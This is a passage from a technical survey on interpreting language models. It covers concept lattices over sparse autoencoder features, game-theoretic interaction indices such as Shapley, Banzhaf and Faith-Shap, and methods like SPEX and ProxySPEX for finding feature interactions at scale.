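The same study applied FCA to 36 public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, half of them ReLU and half Top-K. Each type came in three sizes, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and each size had six levels of sparsity. The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. The researchers put two example lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", before each token and recorded the token's activation after layer 12.

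First letters make a good test because we know the correct hierarchy. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The model also has information about first letters, since a linear classifier trained on its activations identified them with 95.8% accuracy.

Exact FCA failed on this table because almost no feature is active on every token that starts with a given letter, so nearly all letters and prefixes ended up together at the top of the lattice. The researchers therefore looked for features active on at least 70% of a letter's tokens. Intersecting all of these features, the standard step in FCA, also failed because each feature misses different tokens. In 84% of cases in Top-K SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs, the intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens.

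The letter's node was the smallest such feature, the one active on the fewest tokens. It matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs. In 55%, the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was typically 2.7 times as large as the letter's token set. The node for b, for instance, also contains "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the feature with the best F1 instead still gave a match in only 5%.

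The extra tokens tend to have the letter in second place. A letter's node contains between 25% and 90% of the tokens with the letter second but not first, and between 3% and 27% of those with it in neither place. The SAE seems to have learned something like "this letter near the start". That explains why most tokens starting with "tw" are in both the t and w nodes, and "tw" ends up under w because the w node is smaller.

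In the correct hierarchy, the category "tw" lies inside "t", "str" inside "st", and so on. Of the 58,104 such pairs checked across all the SAEs, only 0.8% had a separate node for the smaller category inside the node for the larger one. In 39% the two categories shared a node, in 29% neither node contained the other, and in most of the rest the larger category had no usable node.

Going from features to words worked better. For each feature, the researchers found the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. When this larger feature was active on less than 1% of all tokens, the smaller one represented a more specific kind of the larger one's concept in 70% of the pairs they tested. For example, features for Reuters and CNN lie under one for news media. When the larger feature was active on more than 10% of all tokens, this was true of only 3% of the tested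 pairs. Of the features that lie under another, 87% lie under one this broad, so most of the inclusions in the lattice only reflect how common the larger feature is.

The smaller and larger features had nearly perpendicular encoder directions, so the nesting must come from which tokens occur in the data. Comparing the directions alone would not reveal it.

### What two features have in common

In the part of the study most relevant to interactions, the researchers took 120 pairs of features that were active together at least five or ten times as often as chance would predict. For each pair, they gave a language model (Claude Haiku 5.5) 30 tokens on which both features were active and 30 other tokens, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, the model used only the rule to pick out the matching tokens from a new sample.

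The rule fitted 37 intersections (31%) well, with an F1 above 0.7. Tokens with one feature but not the other were much harder to describe, with good rules in only 1–4% of cases. In most pairs, the shared tokens are the most typical ones for both features, and the remaining tokens are mixed.

A language model then sorted the 37 into three kinds. It judged 14 to be true conjunctions. For example, one feature is active on the names of ancient peoples, rulers and places, such as Mesopotamia and Hadrian, and another on words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Their intersection contains words like "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". Another 16 captured only part of what the two features share.

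The remaining seven were novel: the model identified nothing in common between the two features, but their intersection was easy to describe. One pair combines a feature for forms of "add" with one for verbs of arranging and sorting. Both are active on verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete, and the rule's F1 was 0.94.

Six of the 120 intersections had no pattern that the model could describe, even though some of these pairs were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. High lift therefore doesn't guarantee that an intersection means anything. Since every pair in the test had high lift, we can't tell whether such pairs are more likely to have a describable intersection than pairs with low lift.

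I put more weight on the 31% than on the split into three kinds. When a language model judged whether an intersection captured what its two features share, it agreed for 38% of the well-described intersections and 37% of the others, so its judgements had no relation to how well a rule fitted.

Even the 31% is probably too high. The samples contained fixed numbers of tokens from inside and outside each intersection, which favours broad rules. A rule for the letter b scored 0.93 on such a sample, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Across the 37 intersections, on average only 41% of the tokens that satisfied the rules were in the intersection.

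The researchers list further limits. They used a single task on isolated tokens, so only features related to words and spelling could appear. They set the 70% threshold, the F1 cut-off and the required level of joint activation by hand, and checked only some alternatives. They added several analyses after seeing the first results, including the count of tokens with the letter in second place.

### Absorption without nesting

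Researchers usually describe absorption as a specific feature taking over part of a more general one that ought to contain it. A lattice can test this description because it shows whether one feature contains the other. In the 31 SAEs with any absorption, the study found 7,067 features that took over tokens from a letter's main feature. None of them lay inside that feature by the 70% standard.

This result follows partly from the definition of an absorbing feature, which is active on some tokens where the main feature is off and is therefore less likely to lie inside it. The finding that about half of the absorbing features' tokens don't start with the letter is more telling.

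In one SAE, the main feature for s missed 682 test tokens. One other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature activates on "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it activates on start with s. The patterns "s near the start" and "st anywhere" overlap, but neither contains the other. When a token fits both, the SAE often activates only the "st" feature.

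The lattice also changes with sparsity. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features and 40 active per token, a letter's main feature was active on 41% of the tokens where a more specific one was. This rose to 91% with 160 active features and 99% with 640. The last figure is a nearly perfect implication, but at that setting the main feature was active on at least half of the tokens of about nine different letters. Two researchers with different SAEs for the same layer could therefore draw quite different hierarchies without learning anything new about the model.

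### Lattices from predictions and from monkey neurons

A table for FCA can also come from a model's predictions instead of its internal features. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) used BERT, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. They gave it sentences such as "the official language of Switzerland is …" and recorded the probability of each language. They combined the results of three differently worded sentences, applied a threshold to turn them into a yes/no table, and built the lattice from that table.

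The best version ranked a correct answer first in 75% of cases for official languages, against 25% for a baseline that compared BERT's internal vectors for the two words. For what animals can do, it ranked a correct answer first in only about 8% of cases. The lattice for languages contained a group of regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. There is no common word for this group, and the researchers count it as a latent concept that the model discovered.

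Any yes/no table has a concept lattice, even one filled in at random, so saying that a concept was "discovered" can mislead. If BERT gets the languages of Switzerland and Belgium right, FCA will always produce a concept that contains both countries, which means the evidence about the model is the accuracy of the table.

The same goes for *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), which extends the idea to models that predict the next word. Xiong fits a direction and a threshold in the model's activations for each attribute, such as "can fly", and proves that the resulting table gives a lattice. The proof is standard FCA once the thresholds have fixed the table. In experiments, these directions recover the attributes of animals, plants, foods, events and mental states with F1 scores between 70% and 83%, while random directions score about 50% or less.

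These scores are much better than the 5% of letter nodes that matched their letters, but the tasks differ because Xiong used labelled examples to find each direction, as the 95.8% first-letter classifier did. A model can represent a human category along a clear direction even if its SAE has no feature for that category.

Endres and Földiák had applied FCA to real neurons long before. They took recordings from a visual area of a monkey's brain, labeled each neuron active or inactive for each image, and built lattices from 12 or 13 neurons and several hundred images. In one lattice, general concepts with three active neurons contained human and cartoon faces, while more specific concepts with up to seven active neurons mostly added single monkey faces. Another lattice had a concept below both "face" and "round", which a tree could not represent.

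To check the result, Endres and Földiák reassigned the images to the responses at random. The shape of the lattice did not change, but a person who didn't know about the reassignment could no longer name the concepts. A lattice's shape alone is therefore not evidence that its concepts mean anything. They also left open whether the brain uses these structures, and suggested recording many neurons at once to find out.

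### From overlaps to effects

For SAE features, the corresponding question is whether two features active together affect later layers differently from the sum of their separate effects. The "ancient names" and "outdated words" features could have an intersection that is easy to describe and still have purely additive effects on every logit. The study of the 36 SAEs recorded which features were active on which tokens, but it didn't remove any features or measure the model's output.

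Compared with a list of itemsets, a lattice gives the order, the exact implications and one entry for each distinct set of inputs. The study found the lattice no more informative than simple counts of overlap for hierarchy and absorption, but more useful for combinations of features. In three Top-K SAEs, the intersection of a letter's main feature with the feature for a leading space matched tokens such as " stone" with an F1 of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for the best single feature.

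Closure could also help in the search for interactions, though the study didn't try this. The closure of a pair contains every other feature that is active whenever the two are active together. In the earlier example, star and coffee appeared to interact only because a "Starbucks" feature was active on 75% of the tokens with both. Exact closure would miss Starbucks, but a 70% threshold would add it to the pair, identifying it as a feature to hold fixed. This method would find a third feature only if the SAE contains it and it is common.

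A lattice could describe interactions directly if its table recorded what a network computes. Schmitt does this for small networks with one layer of ReLU units. For two attributes $a$ and $b$ with values between 0 and 1, the network receives the four products $ab$, $a(1-b)$, $(1-a)b$ and $(1-a)(1-b)$. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is a fixed weighted sum of these products. In Schmitt's example the weights are 2, 6, 3 and −8, so the interaction is $2 - 6 - 3 + (-8) = -15$.

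Schmitt rounds the weights to binary numbers and uses FCA to group the products that share a digit. One concept covers the three cases with at least one attribute present, and another covers the two cases with exactly one. Both fit the negative interaction, since either attribute alone raises the output far above its value with neither, and adding the second lowers it. But the number of products doubles with each attribute, so twenty features would require about a million products.

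## Interaction indices and how they are computed at scale

An experimenter can keep or remove each feature, so twenty features have about a million possible subsets, called coalitions. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are kept. Game theorists study functions of the same form, where $v(S)$ is what a coalition of players earns together. Most measures of interaction grew out of their rules for dividing those earnings among the players. In a language model, a player can be anything an experimenter can remove, such as a word, a sentence, an attention head or an SAE feature.

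Take a game with three players.

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

C adds nothing alone or alongside just one of the others, but adds 2 when A and B are both present. How strongly A and B interact therefore depends on C. Write

$$\Delta_{AB}v(T) = v(T\cup AB) - v(T\cup A) - v(T\cup B) + v(T)$$

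for their interaction against a background $T$, meaning the other players that are present. Without C it is $4-1-1+0 = 2$, and with C it is $6-1-1+0 = 4$.

### One coefficient for every coalition

The Möbius coefficient of a coalition, also known as its Harsanyi dividend, is its interaction against an empty background:

$$m(S) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L) .$$

The coefficient of AB is 2. The coefficient of ABC is $6-4-1-1+1+1+0-0 = 2$, which is also the amount by which C raises the interaction of A and B. The only other nonzero coefficients are those of A and B, at 1 each. The coefficients of all coalitions inside $S$ sum to $v(S)$, so $v(ABC) = 1+1+2+2 = 6$. The coefficients therefore contain the same information as the table of outputs. They express it as a sum of logical ANDs, since each coefficient counts only when all members of its coalition are present.

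*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) computes interaction coefficients for a BERT sentiment model on the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a negative coefficient, but the pair has a large positive one. All the coefficients add up to a sentiment score of +0.98, and removing "never" lowers the score to −0.96.

Six words have only 64 coalitions. With about 20 players, a computer can calculate all of the roughly one million coefficients, and in three prediction tasks of this size, a few thousand of them reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. Other researchers have found the same sparsity in large language models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3–5% of interactions reproduce the outputs for all masked versions of a prompt with little error, and *Reconciling Contradictory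 Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero. Searches with hundreds of players depend on this sparsity.

### Indices that average over backgrounds

The Möbius coefficient of AB leaves out what happens when C is present. Interaction indices account for this, and most of them generalise the Shapley value, which measures a single player's contribution. If the players join in a random order, a player's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that player joins.

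The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four requirements: efficiency (the values add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$), dummy (a player who never changes the output gets zero), symmetry (interchangeable players get the same value) and linearity (the values for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate values). For pairs and larger groups, many rules meet these requirements, as *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains, so each index needs a further requirement.

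The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency. It requires the interaction of A and B to equal A's Shapley value when B is always present minus A's Shapley value when B is always absent, which in the example is $4 - 1 = 3$. For $n$ players and a coalition of $s$ members, the formula is

$$I_{\text{Shapley}}(S) = \sum_{T} \frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T) ,$$

where $T$ runs over all backgrounds without members of $S$, and $t$ is the size of $T$. Every size of background gets the same total weight.

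The Banzhaf interaction index instead gives every single background the same weight:

$$I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}} \sum_{T} \Delta_S v(T) .$$

The Banzhaf value has the special property that merging two players gives a player whose value is the sum of theirs. Ma and colleagues keep each SAE feature with probability one half, which makes every background equally likely, so averaging over their interventions gives the Banzhaf weighting.

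Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restore efficiency. The user chooses a highest order $k$. Coalitions with fewer than $k$ members get their Möbius coefficients, and those with exactly $k$ members get

$$I_{\text{Taylor}}(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T) .$$

The extra requirement here is that an AND of several players contributes nothing to its smaller subsets, except at order $k$.

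Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, treats the problem as curve fitting. It looks for values $E(L)$, one for each coalition of up to $\ell$ players, that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{L\subseteq S,\ |L|\le \ell} E(L) \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} ,$$

while matching the output exactly for the empty and the full coalition. It is the only index of this best-fit type that meets all four of the original requirements.

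| | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Möbius | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 6 |

The values for AB differ because the indices treat the triple's coefficient of 2 differently. C is present in half of the backgrounds for AB, so the Shapley and Banzhaf interactions include half of that coefficient, which gives $2 + 1 = 3$. AC and BC also include half of it, and the triple has its own entry, so the Shapley list adds up to 13 although the full output is 6. Shapley-Taylor divides the 2 equally among the three pairs, which gives AB $2 + 2/3$, about 2.67, and keeps the sum at 6.

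Faith-Shap assigns AB a value of 3 and lowers each single player's value by 1/3 to compensate. This gives C a value of −1/3, even though adding C never lowers the output. The resulting approximation is exact for the empty and full coalitions and off by 1/3 for each of the other six.

The indices differ more for larger coalitions. Each pair inside a coalition of four gets a third of the coalition's Möbius coefficient under the Shapley interaction index, 0.3 of it under Faith-Shap, a quarter under Banzhaf and a sixth under Shapley-Taylor.

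### Finding interactions without dividing credit

Researchers can find out which features interact without dividing the output among them. They built several detectors for this narrower task before applying interaction indices to large language models.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) describes Neural Interaction Detection, a method that uses only a network's weights. Inputs can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method averages the absolute weights from a set of inputs and multiplies the result by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output. It computes that estimate by multiplying the absolute weights of all later layers. The average must be zero when any of the input weights is zero, so the method can use the minimum but not the ordinary mean.

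At each unit, the method ranks the inputs by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. A unit with 100 inputs then yields 99 candidate interactions instead of about $10^{30}$. This works for plain feedforward networks, but in a transformer, attention weights depend on the text, so no fixed chain of weights connects features on different tokens.

Two detectors from 2020 use the network's outputs on a particular input. Integrated Hessians averages second derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. A second derivative measures how the effect of changing one input feature varies with another. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the method first replaces ReLU with a smooth function. Archipelago computes the four-output interaction of each pair against two backgrounds, one with all other players present and one with none,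 and averages the squares. For the pair AB, this gives $(4^2 + 2^2)/2 = 10$. Squaring prevents interactions of opposite sign from cancelling.

### Why growing sets from pairs can fail

Growing large sets from small ones, as Apriori does with itemsets, would make interactions much cheaper to find, but it can miss them. To see how, we need a second way of rewriting $v$, the Fourier transform:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{L} (-1)^{|S\cap L|}\, v(L) ,$$

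where $L$ runs over all coalitions. A Fourier coefficient compares coalitions that contain an even number of the players in $S$ with those that contain an odd number. It is also a rescaled Banzhaf interaction, since $I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(S) = (-2)^{|S|} F(S)$. In the example game, $F(AB) = 0.75$, which gives 3 as before.

An output might be the AND of three features, which is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, or their parity, which is 1 when an even number are present and −1 when an odd number are.

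| | Each single feature | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AND, Möbius | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, Fourier (absolute value) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Parity, Möbius | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| Parity, Fourier | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A search that extends only pairs with nonzero Möbius coefficients never reaches the AND. A search that uses Fourier coefficients, or Banzhaf or Shapley interactions, never reaches the parity, because any two of the parity's features have an interaction of 4 without the third and −4 with it, and these cancel. A search that checks both Möbius and Fourier coefficients can still miss interactions. For example, if the output is 1 when exactly three of four features are present and 0 otherwise, both coefficients are zero for all six pairs.

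Apriori's rule holds under the definition that Tsang and colleagues use, in which a set of inputs interacts unless the function is a sum of parts that each leave out at least one of them. Two features therefore interact if their interaction is nonzero against at least one background. A three-way interaction is the difference between a pair's interaction with the third feature present and with it absent, so if a pair never interacts, no larger set containing that pair can interact.

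But ruling out a pair then means checking every background, and with 50 features each pair has $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion. Sampling backgrounds at random would quickly reveal a pair from a three-way AND, since the third feature is present in half of them. For a pair from a ten-way AND, the other eight features are all present in only one background in 256. A pair's exact support, by contrast, can be computed in a single pass through the table.

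### SPEX and the error-correcting code

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) recovers the large Fourier coefficients directly, whatever their order, instead of building up from pairs. This works if there are few large coefficients and most of them involve about five players or fewer.

The method begins with a carefully chosen set of 256 masks, each of which keeps some players and removes the rest. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs sorts all $2^n$ coefficients into 256 groups and gives the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient, and the sum of such a group is approximately that coefficient.

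The next task is to identify the players in the coalition. Suppose we rerun all 256 masks with player 7 switched from present to absent, or from absent to present, in each one. The group's sum changes sign if player 7 belongs to the coalition and otherwise stays about the same. Testing 1,000 players one at a time would take 1,000 such reruns. SPEX switches several players at a time, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to restore messages damaged in transmission. It then needs only about 50 reruns and can still identify the coalition if a few signs are wrong.

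SPEX does all this with three different groupings. When it identifies a coefficient in one grouping, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two, which may leave a single large coefficient in a group that had two. This takes about $3{,}840 \log_2 n$ model calls in total, or about 25,000 for 100 players and 38,000 for 1,000. Listing all coalitions of up to five players out of 100 would give 79 million candidates.

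Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients to reduce the effect of noise. The Möbius coefficient of a ten-player coalition adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in the outputs combine into an error 32 times as large as the error in a single output. Fourier coefficients are averages, so these errors shrink. All the interaction indices can then be calculated from the Fourier coefficients.

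In the main experiments, the players the researchers masked were words in film reviews and in passages from a reading test (DROP), and sentences in Wikipedia articles from a question-answering test (HotpotQA). They measured faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's output that the recovered interactions explain on new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score each player separately. On short inputs, it was about as faithful as the best indices that list every interaction.

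HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of them than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these labels are a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations. The scoring rule strengthens this objection because it counts the share of an interaction's members that are labelled, so one labelled sentence alone scores as well as the complete set of three.

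A better test is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". A later overview, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms changed little, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors. "Pulling" and "lever" could account for the whole improvement, so it would help to know what happens when only those two words are replaced.

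### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy among interactions

Calling a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many calls. It relies on a pattern in the Fourier coefficients that SPEX had recovered. For each coalition with one of the largest coefficients, Butler and colleagues removed one player at a time and measured the share of the resulting coalitions that also had one of the largest coefficients. The average share was above 80% on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

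This hierarchy resembles the property that Apriori needs, but it can hold even when the pairs inside a triple don't interact by themselves. For example, a pure three-way AND would score 100% because its Fourier coefficients all have the same size, even though its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is at the triple.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added together, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on feature A, then B, then C can represent an interaction among all three. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the sentiment and captioning tasks.

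The trees choose their splits greedily, which limits the interactions they can find. In a three-way AND, the average output is 0.25 higher when A is present than when it is absent, so splitting on A improves the fit. In a parity, this difference is zero for every feature, so no first split helps. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions made of ten five-way parities, which the trees fitted poorly.

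| Players | Number of players | Largest number of model calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words in a film review or a reading-test passage | 256–512 | 16,000–37,000 |
| Sentences in Wikipedia articles | 64–128 | 3,000–7,000 |
| Image patches and caption words | 60–85 | 2,800–4,400 |
| Attention heads in three layers | 96 | 5,000 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 300,000 trained models |

On the first three rows, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear regression that gives each player a separate effect and sets most effects to zero. LASSO stopped improving as the number of calls grew, which suggests that it was limited by its lack of interactions rather than by too little data.

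The experiment on attention heads comes closest to studying the inside of a language model. Butler and colleagues set the outputs of random subsets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. Each measurement took 1.7 seconds, and all 5,000 took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Keeping the heads that ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those that LASSO selected or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Heads in the first three layers had mostly separate effects. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer.

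Finding important heads may not require measuring interactions, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads that matter for arithmetic, using a method that models each head's effect separately. With 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, this method did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations across 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget in this comparison, so the result is little evidence of how well it finds interactions.

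ProxySPEX is no longer the most accurate estimator, and its results describe the trees, which may differ from the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which calculates indices from the trees much faster and can then add an estimate of what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 players. The variance of the added correction grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of order $k$ among $n$ players, so Thies and colleagues recommend it only for fewer than 30 players or when the number of calls is far above $n^{k-1}$. For triples among 1,000 players, that means far more than a million calls.

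### What the search would cost for SAE features

None of these studies used SAE features as players, but the methods allow it, since they require only a list of things to remove and a number to measure afterwards. The amount of computation depends on how many features are included.

Computing exact indices is infeasible even for one token with 64 active features. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computed exact Faith-Shap values for 20 players, or about a million coalitions, which none of the competing programs managed. The largest budget in the ProxySPEX experiments was $8n\log_2 n$ model runs for $n$ features. At that budget, 64 features would take about 3,100 runs. A 100-token prompt has 6,400 active features if we count each token's features separately, and would take about 650,000 runs.

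Measuring every pair against a single background, with all the other features in place, takes less compute. For 64 features, this requires one run with nothing removed, 64 with one feature removed and 2,016 with two removed, or 2,081 in total. Adding all triples brings the total to 43,745. The results are exact up to the chosen order, but apply only to that background.

All of these figures are for one input, and two features that interact in one sentence may not interact in the next. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the measurements on many sentences that contain both features. Itemset mining covers a whole corpus, so it could supply both the feature pairs and the sentences in which they occur.

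### Idioms, syntax and split words

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, compared interactions with linguistic structure. They used GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia text, and their players were tokens, which they removed by substituting the padding token. Their measure for two tokens is

$$\frac{\lVert v(\text{all}) - v(\text{without first}) - v(\text{without second}) + v(\text{without both}) \rVert}{\lVert v(\text{all}) \rVert} ,$$

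where $v$ is now a vector of next-token or masked-token probabilities and the bars denote its length. They call this a Shapley-Taylor index, but it uses only the full background instead of averaging over backgrounds. For A and B in the three-player game, the top line would be 4, not 2.67. The measure is also never negative, so it can't distinguish features that reinforce each other from redundant ones.

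Distance had the largest effect on interaction strength. Tokens interacted less when they were further from each other or from the token to be predicted, so pairs were compared only with others at similar distances. Among words equally far apart in the text, those close in the sentence's grammatical structure interacted more strongly in BERT. This effect was much weaker in GPT-2.

Token pairs within an idiom or other fixed expression, such as "break a leg", interacted more than the average pair. In BERT this held at all distances and was clearest when the predicted token was near, while in GPT-2 it appeared mainly at longer distances.

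This result seems to support co-occurrence as a guide to interaction, because words in fixed expressions often occur together. But the study also found that when BERT's tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, those tokens interact less than average, even though they occur together more predictably than the words in fixed expressions. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that each piece of a split word is easy to predict from its context, while an idiom gives common words a new meaning. If they are right, frequent pairs will include both strong and weak interactions, and lift alone won't separate them.

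### How much depends on the method

Removing a player means replacing it with a baseline value. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention a vector of zeros, an unknown word and the average value in the training data. The choice of baseline can determine whether there is an interaction. In the earlier Starbucks example, the output was $0.5s + c + 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 1)$, and the interaction was 2.5 when absent features were set to 0. If we set them to 0.5 instead, the output is 4 with both features, 2.25 with star alone, 2.5 with coffee alone and 0.75 with neither. The interaction is then $4 - 2.25 - 2.5 + 0.75 = 0$. Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE feature that is nearly always inactive, but much less so for one that is active on 90% of tokens.

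Many coalitions are also unlike anything in the training data. Random masks on a 400-word review remove about 200 words, and fewer than one mask in 10,000 keeps more than 60% of the review. A faithfulness score therefore mostly measures how well the interactions predict a model's response to badly damaged text. The interactions could predict those responses accurately and still misdescribe what happens when only two words are missing from the review. The same concern applies when half the features are removed from an activation vector. The single-background measurement stays closer to ordinary activations, though removing even one feature can produce an unusual combination.

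The indices can give the same interaction different signs. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing, while a group of $g \geq 2$ produces $g$ units minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because people get in each other's way. For any two people, the second-order Shapley-Taylor value is +0.10, the Shapley interaction is 0, the Faith-Shap value is −0.09 and the Banzhaf interaction is −0.11.

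Two people have an interaction of +1.9 if they start from nothing, −1.1 if they join one other person, and −0.1 if they join at least two others. Tsai and colleagues regard −0.1 as the right answer. The indices weight these three numbers differently. For SAE features, reporting the interaction against a few stated backgrounds would be more informative than compressing it into any one index.

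## Experiments that remove or add several features at once

Ma and colleagues measured the joint effects of SAE features in three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six tasks, for a total of 18 settings. The tasks include copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. The measured output is usually the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

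For each prompt, they ran the model on 384 of the coalitions described earlier, each a random subset of the 16 strongest features at one position. They used 256 of them to fit two formulas for the output. The additive formula has a constant and one term per feature, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs. They used the remaining 128 to test how well the formulas predict new combinations.

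### How much of the effect adds up

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the output's variance that a formula of a given order $r$ cannot explain, even with the best possible coefficients:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best fit with terms for up to } r \text{ features}}{\text{variance of the output over coalitions}} .$$

If effects add up exactly, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is zero. When all coalitions are equally likely, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is the share of the variance that comes from pairs and larger sets of features. A set of $s$ features then contributes $I^2/4^s$ to the variance, where $I$ is the set's Banzhaf interaction (for one feature, its average effect).

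This measure gives interactions less weight than one might expect. In the Starbucks example, the average effects are 1.75 for star and 2.25 for coffee, and the interaction is 2.5. The variance is $0.77 + 1.27 + 0.39 = 2.42$, so $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is only 0.16, although the interaction accounts for 2.5 of the 4 logits. A pure AND of two features, where neither has an effect alone, has an $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ of 1/3.

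The median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ in the 18 settings ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained over 90% of the variance on a typical prompt. Pairs accounted for most of the remaining variance in nearly every setting. Adding pair terms raised the average rank fidelity (the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs on new coalitions) from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and it rose in all 18 settings. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms worked less well, so the gain does not come merely from having more coefficients.

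The additive formula was already good enough for many purposes. When Ma and colleagues used it to pick the coalition with the highest output, their pick fell short of the best one by an average of 2.7% of the output's range. Adding pairwise terms to the formula reduced the shortfall to 0.5%.

A small residual can still hide a strong interaction. Suppose all 16 features have the same average effect and $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 0.05. If all 120 pairs interact equally, each interaction is about a sixth of a single feature's effect. If only one pair interacts, its interaction is 1.8 times a single feature's effect. Someone mining for candidates would hope for the second case, but the median residual is the same in both.

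Part of the additivity comes from the SAE's choice of directions. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). The median residual for the mixtures never exceeded 0.18, so the later layers respond almost linearly to these removals whichever directions are used.

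The main experiments used fairly late layers, after which few nonlinear steps remain. At the earliest layers tested, the residuals were between 0.11 and 0.32, and they usually fell with depth, so early layers look like a better place to search for interactions. All the features were at one position, so the experiments did not test features on different tokens that attention combines.

### Adding directions instead of removing them

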